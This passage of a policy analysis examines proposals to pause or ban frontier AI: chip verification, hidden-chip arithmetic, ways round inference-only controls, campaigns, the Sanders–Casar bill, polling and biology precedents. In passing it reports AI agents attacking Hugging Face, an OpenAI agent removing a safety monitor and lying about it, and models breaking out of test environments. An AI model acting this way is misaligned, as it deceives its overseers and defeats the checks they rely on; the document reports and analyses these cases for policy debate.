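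Those tools matter most in the first years, before inference-only chips replace the existing stock. Besides rerunning declared work, inspectors might ask for zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation followed the rules without revealing its contents. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into checking that chips run only inference. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is harder but would let some training continue. A hardwired pause has a similar problem, because if governments decided after four years to allow slow progress, most of their new chips couldn't do the training.

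Finding the existing chips is another problem. Krueger says more than 99.9% could be located and governed. Fithian argues that this is possible because chips are expensive and leave long paper trails. These include tax records, since a business that doesn't declare its chips gives up large tax savings. The argument is persuasive for an American cloud company's chips but much less so for smuggled ones. If the world has 20 million chips that can train models, 0.1% is 20,000, and by one estimate smugglers diverted 140,000 to China in 2024 alone. The Chinese government could probably find many of those, but reaching 99.9% would then depend on its cooperation.

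### How long the pause could last

The authors say a pause could continue for a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The Mint article doesn't give the rate they assume, but an example shows how much it matters. Suppose 20,000 chips stay hidden, and a model significantly better than Astra would take 300,000 chips a full year to train with today's methods. The hidden chips would need 15 years. As methods improve, they will eventually be able to do the job in one:

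years until one year is enough = ln(chips needed today / hidden chips) / ln(yearly efficiency factor)

The efficiency factor is 2 if the computing power needed halves every year.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | 20,000 hidden chips | 2,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.1 years | 22.5 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Two-thirds | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |

With 20,000 hidden chips, the pause lasts a decade only if the computing power required for training falls by less than about 24% a year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it has recently been falling by two-thirds a year.

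The example favors the cheater by assuming that all the hidden chips can be brought together without anyone noticing. Algorithmic efficiency might also improve more slowly if nobody could test ideas in large training runs. But much algorithmic progress needs only a few chips, and the controls named in the Mint article apply only to physical goods. The article accepts that cheating could become easier to hide as algorithms improve. Unless progress slows sharply or governments find nearly every chip, ten years looks optimistic without some restriction on research. The MIRI draft includes such a restriction.

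The same calculation limits the size of the scientific preserves. A preserve with 10,000 chips would take 30 years to complete the training run in the example, but only about a year if the compute required had halved every year for five years. A host government could also seize the site. Preserves would therefore have to shrink over time or be split between countries, which would make it harder for safety researchers to train the models they need.

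### Reinforcement learning and better use of old models

Reinforcement learning is harder to cover with a rule that separates training from inference, because much of it is inference. If generating the model's attempts at its tasks took 90% of the computing power, a cheater could do that part on legal inference-only chips and would need hidden training chips only for the other 10%, which goes to updating the weights.

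The Mint article doesn't discuss this. Holliday's suggestion that the chips could run only approved models comes closest to an answer. After the first update, the model would no longer be the approved version, so a chip that strictly enforced this limit would not run it to generate the next round of attempts.

That blocks the usual method but leaves at least two others. The cheater could have an approved model produce millions of solutions, keep the correct ones, and use them to train a different model on the hidden chips. Or the cheater could keep the approved weights and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model's behaviour. The HC1 accepts adapters, which customers want so they can tailor a model to their own work. A regulator would have to approve each adapter individually or ban them all.

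Models can also become more capable without new training, if developers let them think for longer or give them better tools. Holliday claims only that the chips would prevent recursive self-improvement "through training of new models". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling how people run models. Fifteen can already draw on some commercial technology, but none is adequate against a highly capable state.

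Under this pause, today's models would stay in use and more hardware would be built to run them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes that if dangerous models already exist, controls on inference become more important than controls on training. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have run on inference-only chips.

### The cost to the industry

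Krueger says the plan would not severely damage the American economy. The main reason given is that companies and governments could keep using existing models, and factories would still have chips to make. Retiring the old chips early could still be expensive. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, and 20 million chips at that price would have cost about $620 billion. The chips would lose much of that value anyway as they aged, so a gradual phase-out would cost far less than an immediate one. The Mint article does not estimate the cost or identify who would pay it.

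Developers would lose the chance to sell better models, but those already at the frontier would be protected from new competitors. The paper acknowledges that these companies could become privileged monopolists and says regulation would have to stop them from exploiting their position. Price controls or compulsory licensing of the models might work, though either would give these companies another reason to oppose the plan.

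### Which governments would have to agree

The full ten-year plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has. Krueger's claim that the plan would work without trusting China is fair, but the plan still needs China's consent. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for some time and that this might interest China in joining. Fithian says that if either country openly refused, supply controls could slow it down a lot, but imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

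The proposal's main reason for expecting cooperation to last is that the countries would face the same choice repeatedly, so a government that cheats for an immediate gain risks losing the agreement's later benefits. This argument is weaker if cheating could give a country a decisive lead, since that country might no longer care about those benefits. The proposal's other reason for hope is the containment of nuclear weapons. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, written before the proposal, objects that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that American protection did more than the treaty to restrain allies. Four new nuclear states in over half a century is still a slow spread, but a pause on AI could fail if even one country broke it.

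The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea would also have to restrict some of their most valuable companies. Those governments could begin by limiting sales of chipmaking machines before the United States and China had agreed on anything, but that would only slow the growth of the stock of chips. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan but could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure.

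## The campaigns for a pause or a ban

Since 2023, campaigners have tried to build the political will for a pause before a disaster occurs. Their demands range from a six-month pause on large training runs to a permanent ban. Few AI company leaders have signed anything stronger than a request to prepare for a slowdown.

### From six months to a prohibition

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause for six months and use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts could audit. If the laboratories refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories included the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The organisers at first published names without checking them, and someone added Sam Altman's as a joke. The letter eventually had more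 than 30,000 signatures.

No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. In July, less than four months after signing the letter, Musk launched xAI to compete at the frontier.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that spring to press governments for much more than a six-month pause. The group wanted a treaty to bar anyone from training a general-purpose model more powerful than GPT-4 without first guaranteeing its safety. Its first protest, in Brussels in May 2023, drew a handful of people. In 2025 the group took up a narrower complaint, that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety information it had promised. This won more support from politicians than the call for a treaty had, and 60 British parliamentarians signed an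 open letter from PauseAI's UK branch.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition with no time limit. It would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely, along with "strong public buy-in". According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates. Fortune (2025) reports that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and more than 1,000 others also signed. Supporters ranged from Bannon, a strategist close to Trump, to the Duchess of Sussex. The statement doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition or judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

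On 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the letter does not call for stopping or even slowing down now, which explains how Amodei could sign it while opposing a pause. He did call for a slowdown in his September essay, whose title echoed the letter's.

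### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Sanders first tried to restrict data centres. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction of new ones until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The bill cites both of the Future of Life Institute's appeals. It went to the Commerce Committee.

In September, Sanders and Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on the 3rd and introduced on the 23rd. Their one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*,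 instead describes it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both descriptions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

A law with the summary's wording might outlaw products now on sale, because one could argue that today's best models already match people across a broad range of tasks. That argument is much harder to make under the press release's wording.

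The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. This would let regulators act before superintelligence exists. But OpenAI has already reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and lied about it, so a strict reading of "deceive" could cover existing models.

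Development of advanced AI below the banned level would pause until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

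Some AI company staff endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current course was an existential catastrophe, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

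### How the question changes the answer

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast (Pew Research Center, 2026; Tech Newsday, 2026; Los Angeles Times, 2026). Support for particular remedies is harder to judge because pollsters asked different questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about superhuman AI, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a poll that distinguished slowing down from stopping. Other polls covered companies' priorities (The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*), the Trump administration's priorities (CBS News, 2025) or regulation (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

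| Pollster or sponsor | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and Harris | 2025, US public | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance fast despite mistakes | 77% slower, 23% fast |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | When anyone should develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe |
| CBS News | 17–19 December 2025, adults | Trump administration's focus on promoting AI | 45% too much, 43% about right, 12% not enough |
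| Pew | 17–23 February 2026, adults | Pace of AI, with a "not sure" option | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026, adults | Whether government does enough to regulate AI | 74% no, 13% yes |
| The Economist and YouGov | May 2026, Americans | Pace of AI | 71% too fast |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | Whether to slow or stop development | Most say slow, very few say stop |
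| AP and NORC | 24–28 September 2026, adults | Pace of AI | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share saying "too fast", although the Hugging Face attack happened between the two polls. Fewer people told Pew than AP-NORC that the pace was about right, perhaps because those without a firm view could say they were not sure. The wording of the Harris question strongly favors one answer, since few people will choose mistakes over getting something right. The CBS question of December 2025 mentions the Trump administration, so the answers may partly reflect people's opinions of the president.

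The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, so its poll needs the most care. Its analysts report that nearly three-quarters of adults support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and that just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. The two figures add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. The poll therefore doesn't show that people prefer a pause to a slowdown. When CBS distinguished slowing from stopping, most people wanted development to slow down.

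According to the Future of Life Institute, its president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone except the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development. But people can oppose that kind of development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

Superintelligence isn't the main worry for most people either. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 73% worried about AI hacking secure systems. A politician could satisfy much of this public by protecting jobs without restricting AI training.

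### The White House and Congress

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and rejected a "globalist scheme to control" it. He mainly cites competition with China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, have also raised concerns about regulatory capture. Trump has told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which may confuse the debate about banning superintelligence. His administration has preferred voluntary measures, including a June executive order that created a process for developers to share models with the government before release.

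In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026). Bannon and Sanders both oppose new data centres, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes their alliance as part of a wider political realignment. In 2025 the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on a bill for a federal AI evaluation programme, which was still in committee that November (*Proposed AI and cybersecurity legislation*, 2025). In September 2026 ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

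Neither party has much to gain yet from voters who want a slowdown, because 39% of adults trust neither party on AI, while 23% prefer the Democrats and 21% prefer the Republicans. Sanders and Casar wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, but other Democrats have asked for less. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

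The Democrats then did very well in the November elections, which the progressive outlet Common Dreams called a "landslide Blue Tsunami". Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Senate rules will still require 60 votes to end debate on most bills, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. A ban is therefore very unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029 unless an AI disaster changes his mind or theirs. Narrower measures have a better chance, as the agreement to put chip controls in the defence bill suggests.

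### Whether campaigning helps

Campaigners were addressing a public that already largely wanted AI to slow down. In a mid-2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 American voters, 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules, commissioned the survey. Five months earlier, according to Vox, slowing down had been practically taboo in the technology industry. By 2026, heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

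How much of that change the campaigns caused is hard to know. Amodei attributes his own change to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the Hugging Face attack. Perhaps the campaigners' main contribution was to have proposals ready when such events made politicians look for them. Sanders announced his superintelligence bill about six weeks after the attack became public, and he could draw on a definition and a demand that campaigners had circulated for a year.

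Campaigns can also make it easier for cautious companies to justify a delay, since six weeks looks modest to investors when a senator is calling for prison sentences. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested a related idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, using the animal rights and climate movements as examples. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a radical one, but only when that group used radical tactics, such as property destruction. Radical demands did not have this effect. PauseAI's peaceful protests and the Sanders–Casar bill are radical only in their demands, so the experiments give little reason to expect them to help moderates in this way.

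Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against campaigning for a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that a pause would confine alignment researchers to models no better than GPT-4, cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended, and push research underground or into countries with weaker safety rules. Only the less careful developers would then keep advancing. She did not expect a realistic pause to include every country. David Manheim replied in the same online debate that the aim should be lasting international rules, not a short halt by a few laboratories.

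Belrose's point about research was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Today's models already deceive people and break out of test environments, so researchers could study a lot during a pause. The rebound is a real problem, though limits on the restart would reduce it. Her warning about careless developers depends on the kind of pause. In Gan's models, the total risk fell when a single laboratory almost stopped, but some domestic rules raised it when a foreign follower never slowed down. Campaigners who accept any pause as a first step should take that result seriously.

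Early demands may also make campaigners less credible. If people hear in 2023 that the danger is urgent and nothing terrible happens for three years, they may ignore the next warning. Polls show no sign of this so far, since roughly as many Americans wanted slower AI in 2026 as in 2023, although the questions differed. Campaigners may have lost more credibility with decision-makers. Amodei thought the 2023 request was premature, and Musk's new company made it easy to dismiss the letter as an attempt to hold back OpenAI.

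Another worry is that governments are slow to give up emergency powers. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979 that was still in force more than 45 years later. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and set one of its main surveillance powers to expire in 2005, but kept extending that power until 2020. A department that could inspect every advanced model and shut down companies would have similar reasons to keep its powers. This is at least as much an argument for writing the law before a crisis, when there is time to include an expiry date and judicial review, as it is an argument against campaigning.

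### A slower pace or a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the March 2023 letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. In *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Sanders has the same complaint about Amodei's slowdown, and says that a driver heading for a cliff should "hit the brakes" instead of easing off the accelerator.

The two sides differ partly because they estimate the danger differently. Suppose a slowdown halves the cumulative hazard of reaching superintelligence. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would expect it to fall to about 5%, which sounds like a great success. But someone who puts it at 75% would expect it to fall only to 50%, and would be right to call that unacceptable.

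Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says the waiting periods in Amodei's November plan are too short, and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". He is right about the waiting periods, which restrain research less as it speeds up. But his claim about the whole plan is too strong, because a regulator could also block models at capability thresholds. Nobody has set those thresholds, and whether the regulator's power would slow progress depends on them.

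Amodei rejects a pause because of foreign competition, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident that AI can be safe, or why he thinks he would notice if he were wrong. This is the weakest part of Amodei's case. In February, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and in November it acquired public shareholders who would lose a great deal if it stopped. Karpf, who believes Amodei is sincere, observed in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

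Westover and Sheffield's objection to case-by-case approval also applies to a ban, because a regulator enforcing the Sanders–Casar bill would have to decide whether a planned model would be superintelligent. The precursor list helps only if the tests for deception and self-modification are good. A halt to all large training runs, as Yudkowsky wants, would avoid most of these judgments, but the public would lose much more and the halt would be even harder to get through Congress.

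### Two moratoria in biology

Biologists have twice stopped a line of research because it might be dangerous. In July 1974, a committee of American scientists under Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins, and the second would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

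The same committee called for an international meeting, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Some experiments needed sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous stayed off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

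The second case began in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at government laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. The pause had no set end date and lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects. It never applied to private or foreign funding.

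The scope of the pause on virus research caused problems because it depended on predicting an experiment's result. The pause initially covered about 20 projects, including some vaccine-related work, and the NIH later exempted roughly half. In 2016 the NIH let one project on bat coronaviruses continue on condition that the researchers stop if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH later accused them of failing to report such a result promptly, which they disputed. An AI capability threshold has the same weakness if the regulator relies on the developer to report when a model crosses it.

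Berg's committee avoided this by naming experiments that any biologist could recognise in advance. A limit on training compute is similar, while the bill's ban on precursor characteristics is closer to the gain-of-function pause. But the 1974 moratorium had advantages that AI lacks. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most relied on public grants. No industry yet depended on the results, so a biologist who waited seven months risked losing a discovery to a rival, but not billions in revenue. Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, did not open until 1976.

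The March 2023 letter proposed a pause with a time limit but no body like Berg's committee to arrange what would follow. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a department to write rules but sets no deadline for them, and its pause would last until they were written. Existing agencies took more than three years to agree on a review procedure for a small group of virus experiments. A new department that had to hire its staff first could easily take as long, so the temporary pause would probably last for years unless Congress set a deadline for the rules.

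President Trump has accepted a pause with this structure before. In May 2025 he ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.
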